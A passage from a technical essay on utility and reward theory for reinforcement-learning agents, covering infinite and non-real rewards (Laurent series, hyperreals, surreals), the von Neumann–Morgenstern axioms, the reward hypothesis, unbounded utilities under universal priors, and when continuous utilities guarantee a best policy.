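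If the infinite reward is replaced with 1,000,000, blue is still the better button after press 524,288 (2¹⁹). The next blue reward is 524,288 presses away, and the red button would pay only 524,288 in that time. The first wait longer than 1,000,000 presses comes after press 1,048,576 (2²⁰), because the next blue reward is at press 2,097,152 (2²¹). The red button would pay 1,048,576 during that wait, which is 48,576 more than the blue one. Every later wait is longer, so an agent that adds up its rewards switches to red and never goes back.

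Replacing the infinite reward with a larger finite number only delays the switch. With a billion, the agent switches after press 2³⁰. Discounting makes it switch sooner. At γ = 0.999 and with a finite reward of 1,000,000, the agent will wait at most 6,906 presses for a blue reward, so it switches after press 8,192. An infinite reward would not have this problem, because multiplying it by γ any finite number of times leaves it infinite.

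We could also let the stand-in grow, paying a million times 2ʲ on press 2ʲ. An agent that doesn't discount then keeps pressing blue. An agent with any fixed γ below 1 still eventually stops pressing it, because discounting eventually shrinks the rewards faster than they grow. Alexander objects more generally that we could design these rewards only because we already knew the right answer. In an environment too complicated for us to understand, we wouldn't know how fast the rewards should grow.

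The example assumes that a single press can give an infinite reward. In a stream of 0s and 1s, no step gives more than 1, and only the total over infinitely many steps can be infinite.

### Learning from comparisons

Alexander suggests two solutions. One is *preference-based reinforcement learning*, in which the teacher, instead of giving numerical rewards, tells the agent which of two actions, or sequences of actions, is better. This method can express any ranking the teacher can apply, including one that places an outcome above everything in an endless series.

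A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to guide the agent under uncertainty. Knowing that y is better than every xn doesn't settle whether a 1% chance of y is better than x5 for certain, so the teacher would have to compare gambles as well as outcomes. The teacher can also make only finitely many comparisons, and any finite set of consistent comparisons between outcomes fits some real-valued score. Many preference-based methods fit such a score and then train the agent on it, so they still rely on real numbers.

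### Laurent series

The other way out is to keep numerical rewards but use a larger number system. The most concrete of Alexander's candidates is the *formal Laurent series*, a sum of powers of a symbol ε, each multiplied by a real number, such as

5ε⁻¹ − 2 + 3ε.

We treat ε as a positive number smaller than every positive real. Then ε⁻¹ is infinite, ε⁻² is infinitely larger than ε⁻¹, and so on. A series in ε may contain infinitely many positive powers but only finitely many negative ones. To compare two series, we find the lowest power of ε at which their coefficients differ. The series with the larger coefficient there is greater, so 0.00001ε⁴ is greater than 999,999ε⁵.

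This is a lexicographic order again, with real coefficients in place of 0s and 1s. It even gives the tie-breaking agent a utility, f(b2b3b4...) + b1ε, where f is the base-3 utility for the lexicographic order.

When there are finitely many outcomes, we calculate an expected value by multiplying each outcome's coefficients by its probability and adding up the results. If death is worth −ε⁻¹ and a successful operation is worth 5, an operation with a 1% risk of death is worth −0.01ε⁻¹ + 4.95. The agent compares the risks of death first and the benefits second. With infinitely many outcomes, the sums of the coefficients may not converge.

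A computer can exactly handle series with finitely many terms and rational coefficients. With endless series, as with streams, it may never be able to confirm that two are equal.

Laurent series also cannot measure every payoff. They can measure payoffs that are infinitely better than others, but not one that exceeds every payoff in an endless sequence where each is infinitely better than the last. For example, if we represent running times of n, n², n³, ... by ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³, ..., no Laurent series is large enough to represent 2ⁿ, because every Laurent series has a largest infinite power and a high enough power of ε⁻¹ exceeds it. Alexander proves a general version of this and points out that the strength of mathematical theories has the same structure as the running times.

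### Hyperreal totals

The *hyperreal numbers*, unlike the reals, can represent one payoff as infinitely better than another. Each hyperreal is given by an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... gives an infinite number called ω, and 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... gives the infinitesimal 1/ω. We add, multiply and compare hyperreals one position at a time.

To compare two sequences that keep switching which is larger, we need a rule that says which sets of positions count as "large". Two sequences give the same number if they agree on a large set. For every set of positions, either the set or its complement must be large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set must also be large, and so must the overlap of two large sets. Sets that leave out only finitely many positions are always large. Such a rule is called a *free ultrafilter*. If the odd positions form a large set, then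 1, 0, 1, 0, ... equals 1, and otherwise it equals 0.

Ord uses these numbers to value endless streams without discounting. The value of a stream is the hyperreal given by its running totals:

| Stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1111... | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | ω |
| 0111... | 0, 1, 2, 3, ... | ω − 1 |
| 1010... | 1, 1, 2, 2, ... | (ω + 1)/2 if the odd positions are large, ω/2 if not |
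| 0101... | 0, 1, 1, 2, ... | (ω − 1)/2 if the odd positions are large, ω/2 if not |
| A reward at steps 1, 4, 9, 16, ... | 1, 1, 1, 2, ... | √ω, rounded down |

Losing one reward lowers the total by exactly 1, even when the total is infinite. The method satisfies both strong Pareto and anonymity, which no real-valued utility can do. Pivato supports it by showing that anonymity, a form of independence between steps and a weak continuity condition together imply a ranking by sums of this kind.

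Expected values also look natural. A fair coin toss between endless 1s and endless 0s is worth ω/2, which equals the value of 1010... if the even positions are large and is half a reward less if the odd positions are large. But a one-in-a-million chance of endless 1s is worth ω/1,000,000, which is more than any guaranteed finite number of rewards. Ord accepts that the theory is fanatical in this sense, and replies that very large finite payoffs cause similar problems.

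The St Petersburg gamble pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ for each positive integer n. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the ordinary sum is infinite. Ord's method values the gamble at log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any positive real fraction of ω. But every prize is finite, so someone who traded a sure payoff of that value for the gamble would always regret it.

The main drawback is that nobody can specify a free ultrafilter. Its existence depends on the axiom of choice, and Alexander thinks this severely limits the practical use of hyperreal rewards and may rule it out. Ord prefers to assert only what holds for every ultrafilter. One stream is then definitely better than another exactly when it is better by strict overtaking, so 1010... and 0101... remain unranked. The hyperreals also give each difference a size, which overtaking doesn't.

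Ord also considers averaging over all ultrafilters. If the odd positions are large under half of them, 1010... would be better than 0101... by 1/2 on average, which matches limit-discounted utility. But Ord hasn't found a satisfactory way to define the average.

The method doesn't resolve the two-button example, because it adds up real-valued rewards and doesn't assign a value to a single infinite payoff. If the reward at every step were ω, the natural total would be ω × ω = ω². But the stream of rewards 1, 3, 5, 7, ... has running totals 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., so its value is also ω², even though its reward is smaller at every step. Ord acknowledges this conflict and leaves it open.

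### Surreal numbers

The *surreal numbers*, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s, can be constructed without an ultrafilter. Each number is defined by a set of smaller numbers on the left and a set of larger ones on the right. If both sets are empty, the number is 0. With 0 on the left and nothing on the right, it is 1. With all the whole numbers on the left and nothing on the right, it is ω, and with 0 on the left and 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... on the right, it is 1/ω. Continuing this way produces every real number, an endless hierarchy of infinities, and copies of the other well-known systems that extend the reals.

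*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) builds a theory of expected utility on the surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers such as ω. A coin toss between ∞ and 10,000 is worth the same as one between ∞ and −10,000, since both have expected value ∞. With ω in place of ∞, the first is worth ω/2 + 5,000 and the second ω/2 − 5,000. A 90% chance of gaining ω with a 10% chance of losing it is worth 0.8ω, but the same gamble with ∞ has no defined value because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

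Their best argument against replacing infinite payoffs with finite ones is the case of Theresa, who gives probability 0.6 to the god Odin and 0.4 to the god Ra. Each god offers his own followers an infinitely good afterlife. Theresa follows Odin, and no amount of money will persuade her to change, although she values every extra dollar as much as the last. If we value the afterlife at a finite number n, any payment worth more than 0.2n should persuade her. If we value it at ω, the difference between her options is 0.2ω, which is greater than any finite payment.

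Chen and Rubio's theory of surreal utilities allows probabilities to be infinitesimal, and its version of continuity requires that some surreal probability always balances the options. If a dollar is worth 1 and Theresa's confidence in Odin exceeded her confidence in Ra by only 1/ω, the difference would be worth (1/ω) × ω = 1, so two dollars would change her mind. Chen and Rubio admit that their theory can't describe someone who would still refuse the money.

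The proof also assumes finitely many possible states, so it covers a choice between a few known payoffs but not fair coin flips that continue forever.

Computation is another obstacle. A program can work with simple surreals such as ω + 3, but the full system has no highest level, and no program can list even all the levels that programs can describe. Alexander infers that any particular agent could understand rewards only up to some level. Alexander still considers surreals the most promising rewards for AGI, but hesitates to call them practical.

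### Are real numbers enough for the preferences that matter?

A simpler reply is that an agent can ignore preferences infinitely weaker than its others. Academian (2010) defends this view in *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on LessWrong. Someone might prefer green socks to red ones but refuse to give up any chance of immortality for them, however small. The continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern rules out this combination. But we can call a preference *weak* if another preference at stake is infinitely stronger, and *strong* otherwise. When immortality is at stake, the preference about socks is weak. A real-valued utility can then represent the strong preferences and give both colors of socks the same value.

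A second utility could decide between the socks when the first gives an exact tie. Academian expects this to happen rarely, because almost any choice slightly affects the more important goal. An agent with time to spare should therefore keep thinking about immortality rather than socks. Lehmann's theory similarly ignores any difference that is infinitesimal compared with the total. Adding a magazine as a consolation prize then makes a lottery ticket for a holiday no better, though the magazine alone is still better than nothing.

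This is a good reply for someone with one overriding goal. It also has the odd consequence that such a person would almost never choose socks by colour, because they would choose whichever pair made immortality even very slightly more likely.

The reply fails if there is no strongest preference. Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 1, ω, ω², ω³ and so on. The preference for ω over 1 is infinitely weaker than the preference for ω² over ω, which is infinitely weaker than the preference for ω³ over ω², and so on. Every preference counts as weak because it is infinitely weaker than some other, so a utility that records only strong preferences gives every payoff the same number.

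Endless streams of 0s and 1s don't cause this problem, since none has a total above ω, but ties between them are common. Dividing a stream's hyperreal total by ω and dropping the infinitesimal part gives its long-run average, whenever it has one. The average preserves the strong preferences but loses the rest, including any finite loss. An agent that cares about finite losses also needs the finite part of the total.

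## From ranking streams to choosing between gambles

An agent that doesn't know which stream each choice will bring has to choose between *gambles*, which lead to different streams with different probabilities. A ranking of streams doesn't determine these choices, so two agents that rank all streams the same way can choose different gambles.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a proof that an agent's choices between gambles maximise the expected value of some real-valued utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Below, A, B and C are streams or gambles, and pA + (1 − p)C is the gamble that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise.

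1. Completeness: for any A and B, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

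Completeness requires that any two options be ranked or judged equally good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* contrasts liking apples and bananas equally, which the axiom allows, with being unable to compare justice and mercy, which it rules out. Overtaking violates completeness because it leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Transitivity rules out circular preferences.

Under independence, an outcome that both gambles share must not affect the choice between them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend this by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but hasn't revealed the result. If the coin selected C, the shared outcome, the agent's choice makes no difference. Otherwise, the agent is choosing between A and B.

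An agent that wants to take as much risk as it can within a limit violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an example that we can reduce to two outcomes. The risky outcome earns 1 and the safe one earns 0, and the agent must keep the probability of the risky outcome at or below 50%. It prefers a fair coin toss between the two outcomes to the risky outcome for sure, because the sure risky outcome breaks the limit. If we mix each option half and half with the safe outcome, the coin toss becomes a 25% chance of the risky outcome and the sure risky outcome becomes a 50% chance. The agent's preference then reverses, because the 50% chance is within the limit and earns more on average.

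What independence rules out also depends on whose randomness it covers. Some training methods give an agent a bonus for choosing actions at random. If independence applies to the agent's own coin flips, it forbids this bonus, because a flip between two equally good actions must be as good as either. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment, which allows the bonus.

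The continuity axiom rules out payoffs that are infinitely better than others. It concerns changes in probability, and it neither implies nor follows from continuity on Cantor space, which requires streams that share a long enough prefix to have similar utilities. The utility that gives endless 1s the value 1 and every other stream 0 is discontinuous on Cantor space, but an agent that maximises its expected value satisfies all four axioms.

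The opposite case is an agent that compares gambles step by step. It prefers the gamble with the higher probability of a reward at step 1. If those probabilities are equal, it compares the ones at step 2, and so on. Its ranking of sure streams is lexicographic and therefore continuous on Cantor space, and the agent satisfies the first three axioms. But no value of p makes it indifferent between 1000... for certain and a gamble that gives endless 1s with probability p and endless 0s otherwise. It prefers 1000... whenever p is below 1 and the gamble when p is 1.

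This agent still has a kind of utility. Shakerinava and colleagues start from a 1954 theorem by Hausner about agents that satisfy every axiom except continuity. Such an agent maximises expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers, and the agent compares the lists lexicographically. For the step-by-step agent, each stream's utility is the stream itself.

When all four axioms hold, we can construct the utility from the agent's choices. We assign a utility of 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Any other utility that works differs from this one only by a positive factor and an added constant.

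### One reward now or a chance of endless rewards

An agent chooses between 1000... for certain and a gamble that gives endless 1s with probability p and endless 0s otherwise. This choice shows how much two utilities can differ. Each row gives the p at which the agent is indifferent.

| Utility | Value of 1000... | Value of endless 1s | Indifferent at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-3 utility f | 2/3 | 1 | p = 2/3 |
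| Square of f | 4/9 | 1 | p = 4/9 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | p = 0.9 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 1 | 1.67 | p = 0.6 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 10 | p = 0.1 |

The first four utilities rank sure streams lexicographically, so an agent with any of them never gives up a reward at step 1 for a sure stream of later ones. But an agent with utility f gives up a sure reward at step 1 for a 70% chance of endless rewards. By stretching or squeezing f without changing how it ranks sure streams, we can set the agent's point of indifference at any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Only the step-by-step agent refuses every such gamble, and it has no real-valued utility.

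An agent that values streams by their discounted sum is indifferent at p = 1 − γ, so γ measures its attitude to this gamble as well as its patience. With γ = 0.9, the agent accepts the gamble whenever p is above 10%.

### Two coins with the same expected reward

Suppose one machine flips a fair coin once, then gives a reward at every step if it lands heads and never gives one if it lands tails. Another machine flips a fair coin at every step and gives a reward for each head. At γ = 0.9, both have an expected discounted sum of 5.

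They are equal for every other γ too, and for any other way of weighting the steps. The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so it does not depend on how the steps are correlated. It depends only on the chance of a reward at each step, which is 50% under both machines.

Utilities on whole streams can tell the machines apart:

| Utility of a stream | One coin | New coin each step |
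|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Square root of that sum | 1.58 | 2.22 |
| Square of that sum | 50 | 26.3 |
| 1 if there is ever a reward, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 if steps 1 and 2 both have rewards, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An agent that maximises the expected square root is risk-averse, so it avoids the single coin, which leaves it with nothing half the time. The last row fits someone who wants to see both halves of a film, because using a single flip for both steps doubles the chance of seeing the whole film.

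All of these agents satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The axioms therefore don't imply that an agent should maximise expected discounted reward, and any argument for doing so needs further conditions.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling and colleagues work out exactly which preferences fit this description. They start with preferences over gambles between finite histories.

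If a reward may depend on the entire history, the four axioms are enough. We can define the reward at each step as the change in utility that the step causes, and these changes add up to the utility of the history. But an agent would need a perfect memory to compute such a reward. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when a reward can depend only on the latest experience. Such a reward requires a fifth axiom.

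They call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single experience, such as a 0 or a 1 in a stream, and let tA be the gamble A with t placed in front. For each t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If we write the expected utilities of both gambles, set them equal and multiply by 1 + γ(t), we get

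u(tA) + γ(t)u(B) = u(tB) + γ(t)u(A),

which rearranges to

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

So placing t in front of two continuations multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories t delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when there is a reward r(t) for each experience such that

u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

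for every history h, with the empty history worth 0.

The factor γ(t) can differ between experiences. For example, suppose an agent wants one reward as soon as possible and has no use for any more. We can set r(1) = 1, γ(1) = 0, r(0) = 0 and γ(0) = 0.9. A stream with k 0s before its first 1 is then worth 0.9ᵏ. This agent distinguishes the two coins, valuing the single flip at 0.5 and the repeated flips at about 0.91. To get the ordinary discounted sum, the fifth axiom must hold with the same γ for every experience.

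Wanting the first two entries of a stream to differ breaks the fifth axiom. After a 1 the agent prefers 000... to 111..., and after a 0 it prefers 111... to 000.... The axiom doesn't allow this reversal, because multiplying a difference by a number from 0 to 1 can't change its sign. The preference satisfies the other four axioms, since the agent can maximise the probability that the entries differ. Bowling and colleagues find the same problem in an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in two situations. Including the earlier action in the description of the agent's current situation solves the problem.

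### Other routes to a discount factor

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace the fifth axiom with *memorylessness*, which requires that what has already happened never affects the ranking of what could follow. This gives the same formula, except that the multiplier can be any positive number, including one above 1. Their stronger *additivity* condition applies the same requirement to a single branch of a gamble while the other branches stay fixed, and it forces the multiplier to be 1.

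| Added to the four axioms | Utility of a history that starts with t |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any function of the whole history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) × utility of the rest, where m(t) is above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t) × utility of the rest, where γ(t) is from 0 to 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference with one γ | r(t) + γ × utility of the rest |
| Additivity | r(t) + utility of the rest |

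An agent with additive preferences can still discount if each step might be its last. A 10% chance that the process ends after each step has the same effect on expected reward as γ = 0.9.

Pitis compares pairs of a starting state and a policy, and adds three conditions to the four axioms. The agent is indifferent between policies that lead to the same behaviour. If it prefers one plan for what follows an action, it still prefers that plan after acting. The utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of never switching as n grows. These conditions give a multiplier that depends on the state and action.

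Pitis uses an example to argue that a fixed discount factor γ is too restrictive. An agent walks forever along one of three paths on the side of a cliff. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle path is worth 0, and staying on the low path is worth 100. Pitis also assigns values to four routes that change paths. With γ = 0.9, rewards chosen to match the values of the high path and those four routes imply values of −20 for the middle path and −30 for the low path, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one. Every other fixed γ below 1 has the same problem.

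Pitis shows that a fixed γ can still give the best policy its correct value, if a best policy exists. Only worse policies get incorrect values, but a learning agent may never find the best policy.

All these results also need a rule for extending preferences to endless histories. Bowling and colleagues assume that an agent prefers policy A to policy B if, from some n on, it always prefers the first n steps produced by A to the first n produced by B. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that other rules are possible. When γ is 1, Bowling and colleagues' rule amounts to weak overtaking applied to expected totals, so it can't compare the block stream with 1010.... An agent can therefore have complete preferences over finite histories but incomplete preferences over policies.

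### Goals that no single reward expresses

A designer often has several goals, such as a taxi's safety, punctuality and energy use, and gives each its own reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can replace them all and still rank every policy correctly. They prove that such a reward exists only if some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards also ranks every policy correctly.

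This excludes several natural goals, apart from trivial cases:

- maximise one reward and use another only to break ties
- maximise whichever reward is doing worst
- reach a minimum level on as many rewards as possible
- maximise one reward while keeping another above a minimum

The second goal shows why. Suppose each action earns one unit of one of the two rewards. To raise the lower total, the agent has to know which total is lower, so its best action depends on the past. But an agent that maximises a single discounted reward of this kind always has a best policy that doesn't depend on the past.

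Risk aversion causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a designer prefers a policy that always earns a total of 5 to one that earns 11 or 0 with equal chances. The second policy has the higher expected total, 5.5, but the first has the higher expected square root of the total, 2.24 compared with 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 1/2, no new reward function can have a discounted sum equal to the square root of the old one. Under that condition, if two reward functions rank all endless histories the same way, their discounted sums can differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

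They leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary. A small example shows that some condition of this kind is. Let γ be 0.2, and suppose each step has one of three outcomes. One reward function gives them 0, 0.4 and 1, and another gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Later steps can make up a difference of at most 0.25, which is less than any gap between the rewards, so both functions rank all histories in the same lexicographic order. But they rank some gambles differently. The middle outcome forever is worth 0.5 under the first function and 0.625 under the second. A gamble with a 45% chance of the best outcome forever and a 55% chance of the worst outcome forever is worth about 0.56 under both, so it ranks above the middle outcome forever under the first function and below it under the second.

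Penalising variance also makes an agent cautious, but it violates a different axiom, independence. Suppose the agent's score is its expected total minus three times the variance. A sure total of 1 scores 1 and a sure total of 0 scores 0, but a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Because the agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0, independence requires it to prefer the coin toss to a sure 0, but it prefers the sure 0. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem with variance penalties to the fifth axiom and suggest adding information to the agent's state. This fix works for the square root, which satisfies the first four axioms, but it can't restore independence.

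*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents whose state includes a record of past rewards, called a stock. According to Abel and Ho, such an agent can pursue goals like keeping its total reward within a given range.

A more general solution is to apply a function to the discounted sum before taking the expected value. Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can express any real-valued utility on whole histories. They choose rewards and a γ that give every history a different sum, so the function can assign each history any utility. f already gives each binary stream a different value, so every utility in the two-coin table is a function of f.

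The function may change so erratically that no practical algorithm can maximise it. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying goals and find that none of the most expressive is easy to optimise.

Skalse and Abate also consider goals about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. If we know the environment, we can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in them. But no single reward function expresses the goal in every environment, since whether the agent can return from a given state depends on the environment.

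How serious these limits are depends on what it means to express a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the goal is just to follow one policy that picks a fixed action in each state, a reward can always express it by giving 1 for the right action and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate call this version of the problem trivial. They care about the ranking of all policies because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one, so the reward must also rank the others correctly.

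### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, but a coin flipped forever can produce uncountably many streams. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, a LessWrong post, uses the axiom of choice to construct an agent that satisfies all four axioms but gives some gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes a value different from its expected utility.

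Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If a gamble is certain to produce a stream at least as good as M, then the gamble is at least as good as M. The same holds for "at most as good".

For a discounted sum with γ = 0.9, this determines the value of endless coin flips. We group the streams by their first 100 entries. Within each group, the remaining flips are no worse than endless 0s and no better than endless 1s. By independence, the whole gamble is at least as good as 100 flips followed by 0s, and no better than 100 flips followed by 1s. Both of those gambles have finitely many outcomes, and their expected utilities are within 0.0003 of each other and of 5. We can use any number of flips in place of 100, so the value must be exactly 5.

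### Why continuous utilities are bounded

The same argument works for any continuous utility on Cantor space, because every such utility is bounded. Suppose a continuous utility had no upper bound. Then it would have no upper bound on the streams that start with 0, on those that start with 1, or on both. We can choose a first entry for which it has no upper bound, then choose a second entry in the same way, and continue forever. Every prefix of the resulting stream has continuations with arbitrarily high utility. But by continuity, some prefix of that stream determines the utility to within 1, which is a contradiction. The argument for a lower bound is the same.

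The proof relies on there being finitely many possible entries at each step. If an entry can be any whole number, a utility equal to the first entry is continuous but unbounded.

On binary streams, an unbounded utility must therefore be discontinuous. For example, let a stream be worth 2ⁿ if its first reward comes at step n, and 0 if it has no rewards. If a fair coin flip decides whether each step has a reward, the result is the St Petersburg gamble, so the expected utility is infinite.

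*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) argues that adding infinite utilities doesn't help. The gamble is better than any finite payoff, because cutting it off after enough flips gives a gamble worth more than that payoff. But the gamble always pays a finite amount, so any outcome better than every finite payoff is also better than the gamble. So no outcome is worth exactly as much as the gamble.

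They also describe how someone with such preferences can lose money. Lin values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers to trade Lin $100 and another such ticket, based on different coin flips, for Lin's ticket. Lin pays $50 to travel to meet the stranger, but learns on arrival that the stranger's ticket has won only $16. Lin's own ticket still seems better than any finite amount, so Lin refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer. Lin would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so staying at home was certain to be better.

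One could reply that rationality doesn't require a person's choices at different times to fit together. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would equally undermine the usual arguments for a finite version of the sure-thing principle. Their argument rules out preferences that make a gamble better than every one of its possible outcomes, but it doesn't rule out infinitely good outcomes.

### Unbounded utility under a universal prior

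The St Petersburg gamble needs carefully chosen probabilities, but De Blanc shows that the same problem arises for any agent that gives a positive probability to every environment a computer program could produce. A probability distribution that does this is called a *universal prior*. It usually favours shorter programs, for example by halving the weight for each extra bit.

De Blanc assumes that a program can calculate a positive lower limit on the probability of each computable environment. He also assumes that the utility is unbounded above and that, for any target, a program can find a prefix that guarantees at least that much utility. The utility in the previous example meets this second condition, since a 1 after n − 1 zeros guarantees 2ⁿ. De Blanc's theorem is that, under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the utility is also unbounded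 below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof uses programs that print a whole number and stop. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. De Blanc proves that B(n) exceeds any given computable function of n infinitely often. We can turn each of these programs into an environment that ignores the agent's actions. The environment repeats everything the agent has seen so far, runs the program to get a number N, and then produces entries that guarantee a utility of at least N.

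The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function, while the largest utilities grow faster than any computable function. Infinitely many of the environments therefore each add at least 1 to the expected utility. Replacing 2ⁿ with log n doesn't help, because B(n) also outgrows any computable function we use to compensate for the logarithm's slower growth.

De Blanc considers several solutions. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions or be one that no program can calculate. For example, if a stream's utility is the length of the shortest program that produces it, the utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility. Wyeth and Hutter use continuous utilities on histories with finitely many possible entries at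 each step, so their utilities are bounded.

A bounded utility limits how far a large payoff can make up for a small probability. At γ = 0.9, no stream is worth more than 10, so the agent prefers a sure immediate reward to a gamble with a 9% chance of any stream, however good, and a 91% chance of nothing.

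## When waiting always looks better

A bounded utility keeps every expected value finite, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent has a best policy. Suppose an agent may stop once, at any step. If it stops at step t, it receives 1 − 1/t, and if it never stops, it receives nothing. Stopping is worth 0 at step 1, 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3 and 0.99 at step 100. Without discounting, every stopping time is worse than the next one, so no stopping time is best.

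Stopping at random doesn't help. Any randomised policy that has some chance of stopping does better if it delays everything by one step.

Mennen (2012), in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, a post on LessWrong, uses this example while extending AIXI to endless lives. Mennen's version of AIXI has a utility that depends on its actions and on the program that runs the world. For each available action, it computes the upper limit on the utility that policies could still achieve, and it takes the action with the highest limit. Stopping at step t achieves 1 − 1/t, but after waiting the agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes, so it waits at every step and ends up with 0.

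Waiting always looks better because the utility is discontinuous, not because it is real-valued. If we write 0 for waiting and 1 for stopping, the agent's actions form a stream in which only the first 1 matters. The utility of this stream is a real number from 0 to 1, and an agent that maximises its expected value satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The utility is discontinuous because the streams 01000..., 001000..., 0001000... approach endless 0s and their utilities approach 1, but endless 0s have utility 0. Wyeth and Hutter give the same example to explain why they require utilities to be continuous. If waiting forever had utility 1, the utility would be continuous and waiting forever would be the best policy.

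### The immortal agent that never takes a holiday

Hutter (2003) describes a similar failure in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". After √l consecutive days of work, an agent can take l days of holiday. It receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work.

If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. If it alternated two days of work with four days off, only two-thirds of its days would be holidays. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for the first 100. The longer its life, the longer it works before its first holiday, and in the limit of an infinite life it works forever and never takes a holiday.

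The agent would fail even if it knew its environment exactly, a problem with infinite lifetimes that Hutter had already pointed out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

In both examples, a sequence of better and better plans converges to a plan worth far less than the plans leading up to it. The philosophical paper *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this "discontinuity at infinity".

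### Why a continuous utility has a best policy

If the utility is continuous and there are finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, some policy is at least as good as every other. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves this for discounted rewards, and the same method works for any continuous utility.

We first need a way to take limits of policies. We can list all the finite histories, with shorter ones first. A policy picks an action for each history. If there are two actions, the policy is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, so the set of policies is another copy of Cantor space. Two policies are close if they agree on every history up to a great length.

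Let V be the least upper bound of the expected utilities of all policies. It is finite because continuous utilities are bounded. Take an infinite sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach V. Infinitely many of them pick the same action after the first history on the list, so we choose that action and keep only those policies. We do the same for the second history, using the remaining policies, and continue down the list. The chosen actions make up a policy p. For every n, there are policies that agree with p for the first n steps and have expected utilities as close to V as we like. This selection always works because the space of policies is *compact*, meaning that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy.

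It remains to show that p itself has expected utility V. Two policies that agree for n steps produce the same prefixes of length n with the same probabilities. Their expected utilities therefore differ by at most the largest difference in utility between two streams that share their first n entries.

For a continuous utility, that largest difference shrinks to 0 as n grows. If it always stayed above some positive number ε, there would be prefixes of every length with two continuations whose utilities differ by more than ε. As in the proof that continuous utilities are bounded, we could build a stream whose every prefix had this property, which contradicts continuity. So the expected utility of p is as close to V as we like, and must equal V.

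In the stopping problem, we can still select a limiting policy. For each step, infinitely many of the policies "stop at step 2", "stop at step 3" and so on wait at that step, so the selection gives "wait forever". But the second part of the proof fails, because the policies' values approach 1 while their limit has value 0.

Mennen proves that if the utility is bounded and continuous, always taking the action with the highest limit achieves the best expected utility. The utility only needs to be continuous for each possible world program separately, because a finite set of programs has almost all the total weight and the rest can't change a bounded expected utility by much.

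The number of actions has to be finite. Suppose an agent can name any whole number n at step 1 and receives 1 − 1/n. Its utility is continuous because it depends only on the first entry, but there is no best number to name, since a larger n always gives more.

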